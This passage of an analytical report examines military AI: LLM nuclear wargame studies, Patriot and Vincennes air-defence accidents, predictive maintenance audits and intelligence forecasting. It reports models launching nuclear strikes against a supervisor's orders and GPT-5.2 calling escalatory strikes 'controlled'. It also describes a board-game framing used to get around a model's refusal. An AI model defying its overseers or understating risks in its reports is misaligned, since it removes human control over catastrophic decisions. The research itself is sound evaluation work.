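As with the Air Force's planning trials, nobody can prove that firing on the boats was right, because nobody can observe what the other choice would have led to. A good outcome is also poor evidence of a good decision. If leaders took a one-in-ten risk of nuclear war in each of ten crises, they would still have about a 35 per cent chance of avoiding war in all ten, and historians might praise their judgment. No great power has used a nuclear weapon in a crisis since 1945, which could reflect wise restraint, luck or both. More history also would not settle how much risk of war an ally's independence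 is worth.

Comparing models with experts avoids these problems because it measures only whether the model does what experts do. But experts can share a mistake, and Lamparth and colleagues say their sample leans towards an American perspective.

Comparing only how often a model and the experts open fire is also a weak test. If half the human teams open fire, a program that tossed a coin would do so about as often without considering the crisis at all. A stricter test would check whether the program fires in the same circumstances as the experts and for similar reasons. Even a model that passed this test would only be as good as the experts, and the study does not measure how good their decisions are.

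### Nuclear games between newer models

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Kenneth Payne (2026) of King's College London had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play against each other as leaders of two rival nuclear powers modelled on the Cold War. Each pair of models played six games, and each model played itself once, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

On every turn, both players assessed the situation, predicted the other's next move, announced an intention and secretly chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. They had 30 options, from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Payne numbered each option for his own analysis, with 0 for a return to the starting position, 450 for the use of tactical (battlefield) nuclear weapons, 850 for a threat of strategic nuclear strikes and 1,000 for all-out nuclear war. The models received only verbal descriptions of the options.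 Nuclear actions carried a 5 to 15 per cent risk of an accident that moved the action further up the scale.

At least one side reached the tactical threshold in 95 per cent of games and the threshold for strategic threats in 76 per cent. No model chose any of the eight concession options, even when losing. When one side took a nuclear action, the other backed down only a quarter of the time. All-out war was much rarer. Gemini chose it once, and GPT-5.2 reached it twice because accidents magnified lesser nuclear actions.

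The widely quoted 95 per cent figure may overstate the use of nuclear weapons. It covers every action numbered 450 or higher, and some of these, including the strategic threat at 850, involve no explosion. A player that went straight from posturing to that threat would count as having reached the threshold for tactical use. In one game, Claude chose the threat because it meant "staying below actual nuclear use".

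GPT-5.2's behaviour changed most with the scenario. In games without a deadline, it crossed the tactical threshold 17 per cent of the time, which was only one case in six, and lost every match against another model. In games with a deadline, it crossed the threshold every time and won three-quarters of its matches. The deadlines also came with different stories, such as a threat to the regime's survival, so Payne could not fully separate the effect of time pressure from the effect of the stories.

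Payne could score the models' predictions of their opponent's next move because each could soon be checked against what the opponent did. In open-ended games, Claude's forecasts missed by an average of 85 points on the numerical scale, GPT-5.2's by 97 and Gemini's by 149. These averages don't show how serious some of the mistakes were. With one turn left before a deadline and victory close, Claude expected GPT-5.2 to stage a nuclear demonstration, but GPT-5.2 threatened a strategic strike and won. Researchers can therefore test a model's predictions in such games, even though they have no way to score its judgment. However, the ability to predict another model may not extend to predicting what a frightened prime minister would do.

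### Different games, different answers

Other researchers have reduced the crisis to one decision so that they can repeat it many times. In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, Touchent (2026) asked nine models to advise a nuclear-armed country in the last round of a contest over a resource. The opponent had no nuclear weapons and could not retaliate, so a launch guaranteed victory. The instructions did not mention civilians and said that the leadership expected to win. Touchent presented the decision as a board game because some models, especially Claude Sonnet, refused to answer a direct question about launching.

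Touchent ran each combination of model, language and scenario 30 times and counted launches. When Alpha, the advised country, was already certain to win, GPT-5.2 recommended an unnecessary launch in all 30 English runs. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so in 40 per cent of English runs, and Claude Opus 4.6 never did. Claude Sonnet's rate fell to zero when the prompt was in Japanese. When the English prompt also instructed it to write out all its analysis in English, its rate rose from 40 to 93 per cent. When the English prompt instructed it to reason in Japanese, the rate was 37 per cent. Touchent suggests that Japanese writing about nuclear weapons dwells more on their victims, but he could not inspect the training data to check.

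Models escalated less in a much larger test by Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026). *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, a project of the Center for Strategic and International Studies and the company Scale AI, used 151 scenarios on nuclear policy and varied which country the model was advising. Eight models answered every version five times, giving about 380,000 answers. In the 76 scenarios on escalation, the model had to choose between no escalation, a conventional threat, conventional force, a nuclear threat and nuclear use. The main measure was how often a model chose either nuclear option, which ranged from 8 per cent of answers for ERNIE to 23 per cent for GLM, both Chinese models. Nearly all of these were threats, and every model chose nuclear use less than 2 per cent of the time.

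GPT-5.2 took part in all three of these studies:

| Study | Situation | GPT-5.2's nuclear choices |
|---|---|---|
| Touchent | One decision, certain victory, no retaliation | Launch in 100% of English runs |
| Payne, with a deadline | Many turns against a rival model | Tactical threshold crossed in every game |
| Payne, no deadline | Many turns against a rival model | Tactical threshold crossed in 17% of games |
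| Jensen and colleagues | One question with five options | Nuclear use in under 2% of answers |

The rows use different units, and a long game offers many more chances to cross a threshold than a single question does. Even so, a government that read only one row would get a very misleading idea of the model. Each percentage depends on the test as well as on GPT-5.2.

Answers also varied when the question stayed the same. In the benchmark, all five answers agreed on only 43 per cent of the escalation prompts. On 24 per cent, a model chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. The country being advised affected how often models chose a nuclear option more than alarming language did. They chose one in 31 per cent of answers when advising North Korea and 10 per cent when advising the United States. Sentences about a threat to national survival and a possible nuclear strike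 raised the rate by at most eight percentage points.

Jensen and colleagues do not call the difference between countries a bias, because states have different doctrines and a good adviser should take those doctrines into account. A quarter of the answers for China that they reviewed in detail mentioned its no-first-use nuclear policy. The researchers did not compare the models with experts, partly because experts disagree so sharply that a fair comparison would need a large and varied group.

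This excuse is less convincing for the results of a small, informal test of a newer model. In *I gave five AIs the nuclear button*, Fitoussi (2026) asked whether to save 1,000 of a country's own civilians by destroying a missile battery, at the cost of 1,000 civilians on the other side. Claude Sonnet 5.5 ordered the strike in none of 32 runs when those civilians were American and in 27 of 32 when they were Chinese. The larger Opus 5.5 did not behave this way. The test is a blog post covering a handful of dilemmas, so it is weak evidence of how common the problem is.

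Tests like this are useful because researchers can run them without knowing the right answer. If a model changes its advice when someone translates the question or swaps the victims' nationality, at least one of its answers is probably wrong. Consistency is much weaker evidence that the advice is good, since a model can be consistently reckless. In the benchmark, Gemini 3.1 Pro gave the most consistent answers on escalation and also chose nuclear use most often.

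### Whether the games cause the escalation

*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) cites a 2025 study of 12 models. As in Rivera's study, models made catastrophic choices in simulations, including launching nuclear strikes against a supervisor's orders. Together with Payne's games, the 2025 study makes it hard to attribute the early results to primitive software, and critics instead attribute them to the simulations themselves.

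Models may escalate in simulated crises because the rules reward it. In Payne's game, the side that took the more escalatory action each turn gained territory in proportion to the gap between the two actions, and a large enough lead ended the game. Conceding therefore meant losing territory, and no victory condition took deaths into account. Touchent's game was designed so that launching was the best move.

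War on the Rocks' *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* describes a small experiment in which AI players led two nuclear-armed countries with an old border dispute. The players set their own aims and could propose any move instead of choosing from a menu. They avoided war, and did so again when one side received extra tactical nuclear weapons. When the organisers told that side to settle the dispute on its own terms, the players used nuclear weapons. The organisers ran each version only a few times, and according to the essay, the results cannot show whether the objective or the models' own tendencies caused the escalation.

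A simulation's rules and a model's training probably both affect whether the model escalates. GPT-5.2 and Claude played Payne's open-ended games differently under the same rules, with GPT-5.2 holding back even as it lost, so the rules alone don't determine behaviour. Rivera and colleagues suggest that models may learn to escalate from academic writing, which covers how conflicts grow much more than how they end. Nobody has tested this by training otherwise identical models on different texts.

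More runs of the same game would not settle the argument. War on the Rocks compares repeated runs to weighing a steak a hundred times with the butcher's thumb on the scale, which gives a precise but wrong answer. Researchers would need to change the objective, the available actions and the rewards one at a time, with several models.

The other common reply is that people escalate in games too. The experts in the Taiwan game did, and game organisers generally expect players to do something, whereas a real government can often wait. But Payne had no human players, so we cannot tell from his results whether people would have been more restrained under his rules. Older evidence suggests that they might have been. Lamparth and colleagues cite J. R. Emery's research on early American attempts to replace human players with computer models, whose play seemed more rational but involved more nuclear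 use. Those programs worked quite differently from language models, so the comparison is only suggestive.

Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, argue that games between language models provide data about language models, not about how people would fight a war. This is a strong objection to using Payne's results to predict a real crisis between governments, but a weaker one to using them to decide whether a government should take a model's advice, because officials then need to know how the model behaves.

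The results depend heavily on the prompts, but this is not very reassuring. A real headquarters would give a model an objective, a deadline and a description of a dangerous enemy, and these are some of the conditions under which models escalated.

### When the model only advises

Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said in some form that people will keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons, according to Jensen and colleagues. A model is therefore more likely to write a leader's briefing than to order a nuclear strike. In Rivera's and Payne's simulations, the models acted directly and each action shaped the next turn, whereas a leader can reject a model's bad advice.

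In the studies by Touchent and by Jensen and colleagues, models gave advice, but nobody received it. In Lamparth's study, people and models played separately. These experiments measure what models recommend, not how much the recommendations would change a leader's decision. Jensen and colleagues list measuring that effect as future work. The experiments on aircraft identification and strike approval are only a rough guide to it, because they did not involve a leader who could question the adviser for an hour.

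Models might also give different advice in open conversation than on a multiple-choice benchmark. When "None of the above" was added to a sample of the benchmark's questions, models chose it in 14 of 24 answers on arms control, and each time they proposed cooperation with conditions attached. The original options were only cooperation or refusal, which probably made the models look less cooperative than they would be in conversation.

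An official can exploit a model's inconsistency by running it repeatedly until it gives the answer he wants. If a model recommends a nuclear threat in 20 per cent of runs on a particular crisis, and the runs are independent, an official who asks five times has a 67 per cent chance of getting that recommendation at least once. He can then present that one answer at a meeting as the system's advice. Requiring officials to record every run would make this harder.

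Asking one model to play several advisers is unlikely to provide an independent second opinion. In the Taiwan game, the simulated team members rarely disagreed, and Lamparth and colleagues wrote that the discussions had a "farcical harmony". The newer models wrote better discussions, but a team described as pacifists still made much the same decisions as a team described as sociopaths. A president who read such a debate might believe that the staff had considered the objections, even though one model had written both sides.

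Advice can also influence a decision without recommending the worst option. Jensen and colleagues worry that if models readily suggest nuclear threats, such threats could come to seem normal. Mild wording can also hide how severe an option is. In one of Payne's games, GPT-5.2 chose several tactical nuclear strikes and described them as "controlled" and "strictly limited to military targets". Under the game's accident rule, the strikes then escalated into all-out nuclear war. A president who read only that description would have learned of this risk only by asking.

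## Accident investigations from air defence

Air-defence crews have both accepted and rejected a machine's advice in combat, while no leader in the simulated crises had to do either. The crews' software was much older and simpler than a language model. Investigators later established what the crews had fired at, so these cases show how human oversight can fail even when nobody disputes the right answer. The best-documented cases are two shootdowns by the US Army's Patriot system in 2003 and one by the warship *Vincennes* in 1988.

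A Patriot battery's radar detects objects in the sky, and its computer classifies each one as an aircraft or a type of missile. The crew can approve each shot or use automatic mode, in which the computer fires unless someone stops it. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the batteries were there to stop ballistic missiles. They had no general role against aircraft, but they could defend themselves against anti-radiation missiles, which home in on radars.

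### A British Tornado

Shortly before 3 a.m. on 23 March 2003, a Royal Air Force Tornado was returning from Iraq to its base in Kuwait. As it began to descend, a Patriot battery's computer classified it as an anti-radiation missile. The Patriot crew saw a symbol for such a missile coming directly towards them, according to the British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), a summary of the official inquiry. The battery sent an electronic challenge called identification friend or foe (IFF), to which a friendly aircraft should reply automatically. It received no reply, and the crew fired a missile that killed both airmen.

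The computer had worked as programmed. It checked for a certain flight profile and other signs, including the lack of an IFF reply. Its criteria were very broad because they covered the many anti-radiation missiles available worldwide, and the inquiry board thought they should have been limited to the known threat from Iraq. A crew that took the lack of a reply as confirmation of the symbol would have counted the same evidence twice, since the computer had already used it.

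The board concluded that the Tornado's IFF had a fault, most likely a power failure that the cockpit instruments did not show. Coalition aircraft also used simpler, unencrypted IFF codes, but the battery had not loaded them. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so its crew could reach headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery. They had no wider picture of the airspace around the approaching object.

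The Ministry of Defence says the crew had about one minute to decide. John Hawley, an Army Research Laboratory psychologist who studied the shootdowns at the request of an Army general, puts the time at less than ten seconds in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (2007). The two figures may be measured from different moments. A minute might have been enough to ask the neighbouring battery about the object, but ten seconds was barely enough to read the screen.

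Waiting would probably have saved the aircraft, because the computer would have reclassified it when its flight path changed. But the Army had trained crews to "react quickly, engage early and to trust the Patriot system", in the inquiry's words, and had given them little practice in identifying false alarms. The crew broke no rules, and according to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004), US Central Command also found that they had followed existing procedures.

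### An American F/A-18

Commanders responded by keeping the launchers on standby, so that nothing could fire until someone made a launcher ready, but they left the computers in automatic mode. On 2 April, a Patriot missile nevertheless destroyed a US Navy F/A-18 over central Iraq and killed its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White.

Hawley (2017), in *Patriot Wars*, attributes the launch to a misunderstanding. Radar interference had produced a false ballistic missile track. The officer in charge at the battalion's command post ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready", meaning only that the batteries should prepare. Because they were in automatic mode, the first available launcher fired. The Patriot missile searched for its target with its own seeker and found the F/A-18 instead.

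Central Command gave a different account, reported in The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004). One battery mistook the jet for a missile and told the command post, which made the same mistake. Seconds later, a second battery did too. The matching reports made everyone more confident, and the command post ordered the launch of two missiles. People therefore chose to fire in this version, rather than setting off a launch they had not intended, as in Hawley's. Hawley spoke to members of the Army's investigation but was writing 14 years later, and Central Command did not explain in its summary what fooled the operators.

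The second look failed in both accounts. In Hawley's, it depended on an officer remembering, under pressure, what the computer would do once the launchers were ready. In Central Command's, the extra opinions came from people using the same kind of equipment. Suppose each battery wrongly reports a missile once in 1,000 occasions. If their errors are unrelated, two batteries will both be wrong once in a million occasions. If every error comes from a cause that affects both, they will both be wrong once in 1,000, and the second report adds no information.

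An Army board recommended reprimanding the officer for not aborting the missile in flight. Hawley considers the recommendation hindsight, and Central Command decided not to punish him.

### Nine missiles and 41,000 flights

The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the Pentagon, noted that the batteries engaged only nine ballistic missiles in 30 days of war, while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. With some 60 batteries in operation, there were millions of opportunities to mistake a friendly aircraft for a missile.

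American batteries fired at eleven supposed missiles, two of which were friendly aircraft. Only about one flight in 20,000 was fired on by mistake, but these mistakes made up 18 per cent of engagements because real missiles were also rare, as targets were in the earlier worked examples.

Nine of the eleven engagements were correct, a precision of 82 per cent. Under the threshold rule, that precision justifies firing if a wrong shot is less than 4.5 times as bad as a missed missile. In 1991 a Patriot battery failed to stop an Iraqi Scud that hit a barracks in Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, and killed 28 American soldiers. The Army therefore had a serious reason to want crews to fire quickly.

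But the average combines two kinds of alarm. Nine of the ten ballistic missile alarms were correct, whereas the only anti-radiation missile alarm was for the Tornado. One case cannot establish an error rate, but success against ballistic missiles was no evidence that the anti-radiation missile alarm worked.

When the Army first fielded Patriot in the 1980s, it advised crews not to use automatic mode. After Patriot's apparent success against Scuds in 1991, the Army came to rely on that mode and reduced crews' training and experience. Operational tests showed that the computer sometimes misclassified objects, but Hawley found that crews' training never included this warning. An Army briefing, quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), said that 12 years of concentrating on ballistic missiles had weakened officers' ability to keep track of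 everything else in the air.

Hawley had warned about automatic mode in 1992, so he has some stake in having been right. The Defense Science Board independently supported his view, judging that largely automatic operation suited heavy missile attacks but was a poor match for a sky full of friendly aircraft.

### Iran Air Flight 655

The *Vincennes* case is usually described as the opposite error. On 3 July 1988, during the Iran-Iraq war, the ship was fighting Iranian vessels when its AEGIS combat system detected an aircraft. Intelligence had warned of an attack that weekend, and an Iraqi jet had hit another American warship, the *Stark*, the year before. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) reports that AEGIS correctly identified a climbing civilian aircraft, but the crew reported a descending military one. The ship shot down Iran Air Flight 655, killing nearly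 300 people.

*What is Human in Judgment?* treats this as algorithm aversion, but Kahn and colleagues say only that the crew did not seem to recognise the information. The difference affects the remedy. If the sailors read that the aircraft was climbing and disbelieved it, they needed more trust in the system. But they may have trusted it completely and misread the information under fire, in which case a clearer display would have helped more than training to trust the system.

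Ding (2024), in *Machine Failing*, looks for the causes much earlier, in how the military buys software. Contractors usually work from requirements fixed at the start, and future operators try the system only near the end, when changing it is expensive. This can leave operators with confusing screens or faults that nobody has time to fix. Hawley told Ding about an early Patriot control panel so sensitive that an insect could change its settings by landing on it. The Army fielded the panel anyway because it had already spent the money.

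Ding's clearest example is the failure at Dhahran, where the Patriot computer's timing became less accurate the longer it ran, making it worse at tracking missiles. Specialists knew about the problem and had written a correction, but had not treated it as urgent because they did not expect crews to run the computer for so long without restarting it. Better judgment by the crew during the attack would not have fixed the software. For the *Vincennes*, Ding's explanation is harder to separate from stress and expectation, and he accepts that several causes overlap in all his cases. He also reports that boards of inquiry tend to avoid examining system design because their officers do not want to implicate senior procurement officials. If so, official reports probably give too much weight to what crews did.

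Fear may explain the decisions to fire better than the crews' attitudes to computers do. In both 1988 and 2003, the crews expected an attack and acted on the more threatening interpretation. They did so whether the computer data contradicted that interpretation, as with AEGIS in 1988, or supported it, as with Patriot in 2003. Believing that a missile is on its way may lead people both to accept a false warning and to overlook accurate data that shows no threat.

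Short decision times make both errors more likely because crews have less opportunity to check. Crews must also decide without information that would soon arrive, such as the change in the Tornado's flight path. Nobody can tell from the accidents how large this effect is, because these crews cannot be compared with similar crews who had more time.

### Army and Navy practices

Patriot and AEGIS can both leave identification to people, identify objects automatically, propose targets for approval or fire on their own. Kahn and colleagues compare the different choices the two services made about these functions. The table also includes Hawley's description of the Patriot crew.

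| | Army: Patriot | Navy: AEGIS |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred control | Automatic engagement by default, in 2002 guidance | Decisions by people |
| People who identify objects | Two in a van | Several qualified sailors, even in automatic modes |
| Training | Rote drills and trust in the system | Warnings that equipment may fail |
| Fatal error | Accepting a wrong classification | Misreading or rejecting correct information |

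The comparison shows that an armed force can choose how much to rely on a machine, and that disaster is possible either way. It is much weaker evidence that these choices caused the different errors. Ballistic missiles can leave too little time for several sailors to discuss an object. The systems also differ more than the comparison suggests. AEGIS crews can switch on identification functions one at a time, while Hawley describes Patriot's automatic mode as mostly all or nothing.

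The evidence about Navy training includes a 1991 manual, which may reflect lessons from the *Vincennes* shootdown three years earlier. The manual warns that IFF may malfunction and recommends sending friendly aircraft to look at the object. But if time is short and there is no correct reply, it says to assume the object is hostile. A Navy crew that followed this instruction in Kuwait might have shot down the Tornado too.

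There are also very few accidents to compare. Even if the two Patriot shootdowns were unrelated chance events, two in 41,000 flights could reflect a long-run rate anywhere from about one in 170,000 to one in 5,700. No similar count of flights is available for AEGIS. *Meaning-less Human Control*, a study of air-defence systems, examines only three airliner shootdowns, in 1988, 2014 and 2020, alongside the Patriot cases.

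The Army later tested new Patriot software with a larger command post, similar in concept to the combat information centre on a Navy AEGIS cruiser. Hawley reports that friendly-fire errors like those of 2003 were still "all-too-frequent" in the test. More people and a better view of the airspace were not enough by themselves. However, the crews' training had fallen short of its goals, so the test could not show what the new post would achieve with well-prepared people.

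Tighter human control also carries risks. After the F/A-18 shootdown, the Air Force, which had operational control of the batteries, barred them from firing without its permission, even in self-defence. Ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for a crew to ask. Hawley says the decision in effect made Patriot unavailable for combat, and it was lucky that Iraq fired no more missiles. He still favours a high degree of automation against a mass missile attack, in which people who intervened too often could be overwhelmed.

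### Systems that learn from data

People wrote Patriot's classification criteria, but some lessons from its accidents also apply to software that learns from examples. Both have trouble with rare targets and shared weaknesses in sensors. Users of either need to know what errors testers have found and what pressing a button will do. Hawley also argues that an automated system with a poorly trained crew is in effect fully automatic. The same applies when an officer approves names from a list without knowing how to question them.

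Learned software is harder to repair. The British board could see that the Tornado had met Patriot's criteria and say that the criteria should have been narrower. A learned classifier may contain no rule that anyone can read and tighten. Its developers could add examples of descending jets without IFF and retrain it, but retraining can change other answers, so they would have to retest it on everything else. Learning might also have helped, because the war's 41,000 flights could have supplied plenty of examples of friendly aircraft, though few or none of Iraqi anti-radiation missiles.

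Lessons about time pressure from air defence accidents apply only partly to planned strikes. A Patriot crew has to decide before an incoming missile arrives. When an officer reviews a building for a strike tomorrow, a headquarters sets the deadline, and a commander can usually extend it by an hour.

Most targeting decisions would be hard to investigate in the same way. The British board had the Tornado's data recorder and wreckage, witnesses from both countries and an ally willing to share what it knew. Investigators would seldom have all of these after a strike on a man in enemy territory. The lack of similar inquiries into targeting software is therefore not evidence that it makes fewer mistakes.

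## Logistics and intelligence in practice

People often call logistics the safe use of military AI, partly because mechanics can collect evidence that investigators of a strike usually lack. Goldfarb and Lindsay's table also lists logistics as an area where machines have the advantage. American audits only partly support the claim that logistics is safe, because the services often kept poor records and rarely measured whether the software helped. Intelligence work varies more because analysts can check some answers within hours but can never check others.

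### From a vibration to a work order

*Military Readiness* (2022), an audit by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), uses the example of a tyre to explain three types of maintenance. Under reactive maintenance, a unit drives on the tyre until it bursts. Under preventive maintenance, the unit changes it every 30,000 miles or three years, whatever its condition. Under predictive maintenance, the unit uses sensor readings and the history of earlier tyres to schedule the change for shortly before failure.

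On a helicopter gearbox, a sensor records vibration in flight. A cracked bearing gives a small knock each time a ball rolls over the crack, at a frequency engineers can calculate from the bearing's dimensions. After landing, the crew copies the readings to a laptop. Software compares them with readings from healthy gearboxes and from gearboxes that later failed. If they look like the second group, the software displays a prompt on the maintenance dashboard. A mechanic decides whether to act and, if so, opens a work order and requests a part. Someone then examines the old gearbox and records its condition so that developers can correct the software.

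This last step supplies the ground truth. The software's misses also come to light, because the part breaks.

### Twenty years of pilot projects

The Pentagon issued its first policy on predictive maintenance in 2002. Twenty years later, GAO found that the services had not fully implemented predictive maintenance on any of the weapon systems it examined, which did not include drones or the F-35. The DOD Inspector General's *Audit of the Department of Defense's Implementation of Predictive Maintenance Strategies* (2022) recommended a way to report which projects and tools existed. Predictive maintenance was most advanced for aircraft, but some Army officials still considered it somewhat experimental.

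Many of the obstacles were in retrieving data rather than in algorithms. Army ground units had too few laptops to copy data from their vehicles, and some aircraft sensors used obsolete memory cards. The Navy increased some sensor readings from one an hour to one a second, but ships had limited bandwidth for sending them ashore. CSET's *Beyond Targeting*, a study of AI tools in military operations, also treats access to data as critical to wider use. A task can belong in the "plentiful data" column of Goldfarb and Lindsay's table even if the military cannot retrieve the data.

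Correctly predicting that a part will fail also achieves little without a spare to replace it. When GAO's auditors visited, the Air Force had no additional spares to support predictive maintenance on its KC-135 tanker aircraft. Predictive maintenance can increase demand for spares at first, because units request a replacement before they have a broken part to send for repair.

During the Navy's first trial on a ship, the crew did not act on the software's prompts, partly because some of the algorithms were wrong. The Navy corrected the algorithms, coached the crew and ran a second trial, in which the crew acted on the prompts more often. The sailors had good reason to distrust the first version, so this increase does not necessarily mean that they overcame an aversion to algorithms. It is also unclear whether the corrections or the coaching made the difference, because the Navy introduced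 them together.

The services report some successes with predictive maintenance. Army officials credit it with avoiding four serious aircraft accidents. In one case, sensors on an Apache helicopter detected a fault in a gearbox that might have failed within hours. The Navy and Marine Corps estimate that replacing faulty parts on their H-1 helicopters avoided 29 emergency landings. After the Navy introduced a predictive tool for the F/A-18 and related jets in 2019, episodes in which pilots were impaired by problems such as lack of oxygen fell by about 80 per cent. This before-and-after comparison cannot separate the tool's effect from that of anything else the Navy did about the problem, and the figures for avoided accidents and landings are estimates of what would otherwise have happened.

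Better measurement would have helped, but most of the services had no measures specific to predictive maintenance. Army officials told GAO that they could vouch for the benefits but lacked the data to demonstrate cause and effect. The Navy was ahead of the others, but its early measure, the share of maintenance that was reactive, was a weak proxy. It aimed to cut this share from 40 to 20 per cent for the F/A-18 between 2021 and 2025. A squadron could meet that target without preventing any breakdowns. If it did 100 jobs, 40 of them after breakdowns, and also replaced 100 sound parts because of false warnings, its reactive share would fall to 40 out of 200, or 20 per cent.

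The Navy has since added measures such as the average time between failures and the hours of unscheduled work per flight hour, which needless replacements would not improve. Progress has been slow elsewhere. In January 2026, GAO still listed seven of its 16 recommendations as open, and six of those concerned measuring or monitoring results in the Army, Air Force and Marine Corps. The Army expected that it might develop its measures in 2027.

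The software may still work. A well-run squadron could probably find out within a year or two whether the software's warnings were any good. The clear metric makes this possible, but someone still has to count how often the warnings are right.

### The F-35's missing records

The F-35 fighter's logistics system, ALIS, contains bad records. GAO's *Weapon System Sustainment* (2020) examined the system, whose more than 65 applications handle maintenance, spare parts, mission planning and other tasks. Much of ALIS is ordinary record-keeping, but predictive software would have to learn from the same records.

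Some F-35 parts have an electronic record that includes how long the part can stay in service. Under the programme's rules, an aircraft can fly only when ALIS holds a complete set of these records. Staff at all five bases that GAO visited said that records were often missing, corrupt or wrong. ALIS would then signal that an aircraft should stay on the ground, often when mechanics knew the part was safe and correctly installed. In June 2018, one base received 263 spare parts, 213 of them without a record. Another base reported that its aircraft had been grounded for 9,262 hours in a year, or 9 per cent of possible flight hours, mainly because of such problems.

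Each of these false alarms did limited harm, but together they changed how people treated real ones. One base had as many as 400 record problems in a week, and its squadron leaders commonly let an aircraft fly with more than 20 unresolved. Staff warned that people who kept ignoring alerts might ignore a genuine fault. If one alert in 200 were genuine, the threshold rule would justify checking every alert when a missed fault was more than 199 times as bad as a needless check. A crash is far worse than that, so every alert would be worth checking, but a base with 400 a week may not have enough mechanics to do so.

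People also built their own substitutes for ALIS. Staff at one base estimated that they spent 5,000 to 10,000 hours a year manually tracking information that ALIS should have recorded, roughly the work of three to five full-time employees. They needed separate records because they did not trust the ones in ALIS, but an important inspection date could easily get lost in a spreadsheet.

ALIS also missed real faults. Pilots sometimes have to restart an F-35's mission systems in flight, which could have severe consequences in combat. According to *F-35 Lightning II*, a fiscal year 2025 report by the Pentagon's operational test office (DOT&E), ALIS cannot log these restarts automatically and pilots have tended to underreport them. The aircraft therefore looks more reliable in the statistics than it is. Software trained on these records would reproduce both errors, flagging too many sound parts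 and too few unstable computers.

In 2014, GAO recommended that the Pentagon measure how well ALIS worked. In 2021, the Pentagon told Congress that it still could not measure the system's effect on the fleet. According to a later GAO update, the Pentagon documented a process for doing so in April 2026, when it was already replacing ALIS with a successor called ODIN.

GAO's *F-35 Sustainment* (2026) reports that the share of time that F-35s could perform at least one of their missions fell from 67 per cent in 2021 to 44 per cent in 2025. The fleet also grew from about 450 to more than 800 aircraft, so the number able to fly some mission at any given time may have risen slightly. The causes of the decline included too few spare parts, slow repairs, corrosion and new aircraft that arrived with unfinished software. Another was that mechanics waited until parts ran out before ordering more, although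 they had data they could have used to predict when to order. The evidence therefore does not support blaming the fleet's poor condition on bad data.

A clear measure can still have a poor target. In 2021 the contractor could earn part of its bonus if 7 per cent of the Navy's F-35s were ready for all their missions, although the Navy required 75 per cent.

### Supply in wartime

One commander GAO interviewed normally made his mechanics resolve data problems before an aircraft flew. He said that in a war his squadron would accept the risk and fly anyway. The human check on the logistics system would therefore weaken when the squadron needed its aircraft most and was flying them hardest.

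War also changes how many spares a unit needs. The threshold rule applies here too: a unit should add spares until the chance of running out falls below the harm from one surplus part divided by the combined harm from one surplus part and one missing part. Suppose a brigade uses an average of four hydraulic pumps a week, with ordinary random variation. If a missing pump is four times as bad as a surplus one, the brigade should accept a shortage in up to 20 per cent of weeks, and six pumps are enough. If a missing pump would leave an armoured vehicle stranded under fire, the brigade might count it as 99 times as bad, in which case it should accept a shortage in only 1 per cent of weeks and hold nine pumps.

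Suppose fighting also triples demand, to an average of 12 pumps a week. The brigade would then need 21 pumps, and its peacetime stock of six would run out in about 95 per cent of weeks. Even an excellent peacetime forecast could lead to this shortage, because both the demand and the consequences of a mistake have changed. Planners would discover the error quickly, but a factory may need months to make more pumps.

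An enemy can make matters worse by falsifying the records. An intruder could ground F-35s by marking sound parts as expired, and mechanics might at first mistake the alerts for the usual faulty paperwork. If they overrode the alerts out of habit, they would defeat the attack without recognizing it. An intruder could also extend the recorded life of worn parts, which would produce no alert. These attacks are hypothetical, but DOT&E reports that testers carried out only three of the nine F-35 cyber tests planned for the 2025 fiscal year, because of staff losses and other funding priorities. It calls for deeper testing of the aircraft, ALIS and ODIN.

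AI is therefore safe to use in logistics only when an error would do little harm and someone would notice it in time to repair the damage. Many peacetime tasks, such as planning oil changes for lorries, meet both conditions, but other logistics tasks may fail one or both.

### What intelligence analysts can check

Intelligence covers an even wider range of tasks. Analysts use software to find objects in images, warn of attacks and assess what an enemy intends. They learn the right answer much sooner for some of these tasks than for others.

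| Task | Example | When the answer comes | How sure it is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | Is there a launcher under those trees? | Hours or days later | High, if another sensor or a patrol gets a close look |
| Warning | Will the enemy attack this town within a week? | After a week | Lower, if the defenders acted on the warning |
| Intentions | Has the enemy's leader decided to invade? | Often years later, or never | Low, since he may lie, hesitate or change his mind |

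Image recognition is the easiest of these to test, although the missile program described earlier shows that a score can be badly misleading when the viewing angle changes. Whether a warning proves correct usually depends on what people decide to do. Probasco and colleagues compare forecasting an enemy's movements to guessing an opponent's next move in rock, paper, scissors. An opponent who learns that the software predicts rock has a reason to play something else.

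A program that judges the mood of social media posts may have learned only one dialect of Arabic, so it would be risky to use it to forecast unrest across the Middle East. Analysts who don't speak the other dialects may not notice that its readings of them are unreliable.

Assessing intentions is the hardest intelligence task to score. Suppose software gives a 30 per cent chance that a government will invade its neighbour this year, and no invasion comes. The forecast may have been excellent or far too high. Checking calibration would require many such forecasts, but invasions are rare and no two governments are alike. Analysts can learn more about the software's accuracy from smaller questions, such as whether reservists will receive call-up orders by Friday.

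### Raven Sentry

The US military tried to predict insurgent attacks in Afghanistan with a program called Raven Sentry. Thomas Spahr, an Army officer who served in the intelligence headquarters that developed it, described the project in *Raven Sentry* (2024), an article in the Army War College journal *Parameters*. Work began in 2019, as the coalition was withdrawing troops and losing sources of information on the ground.

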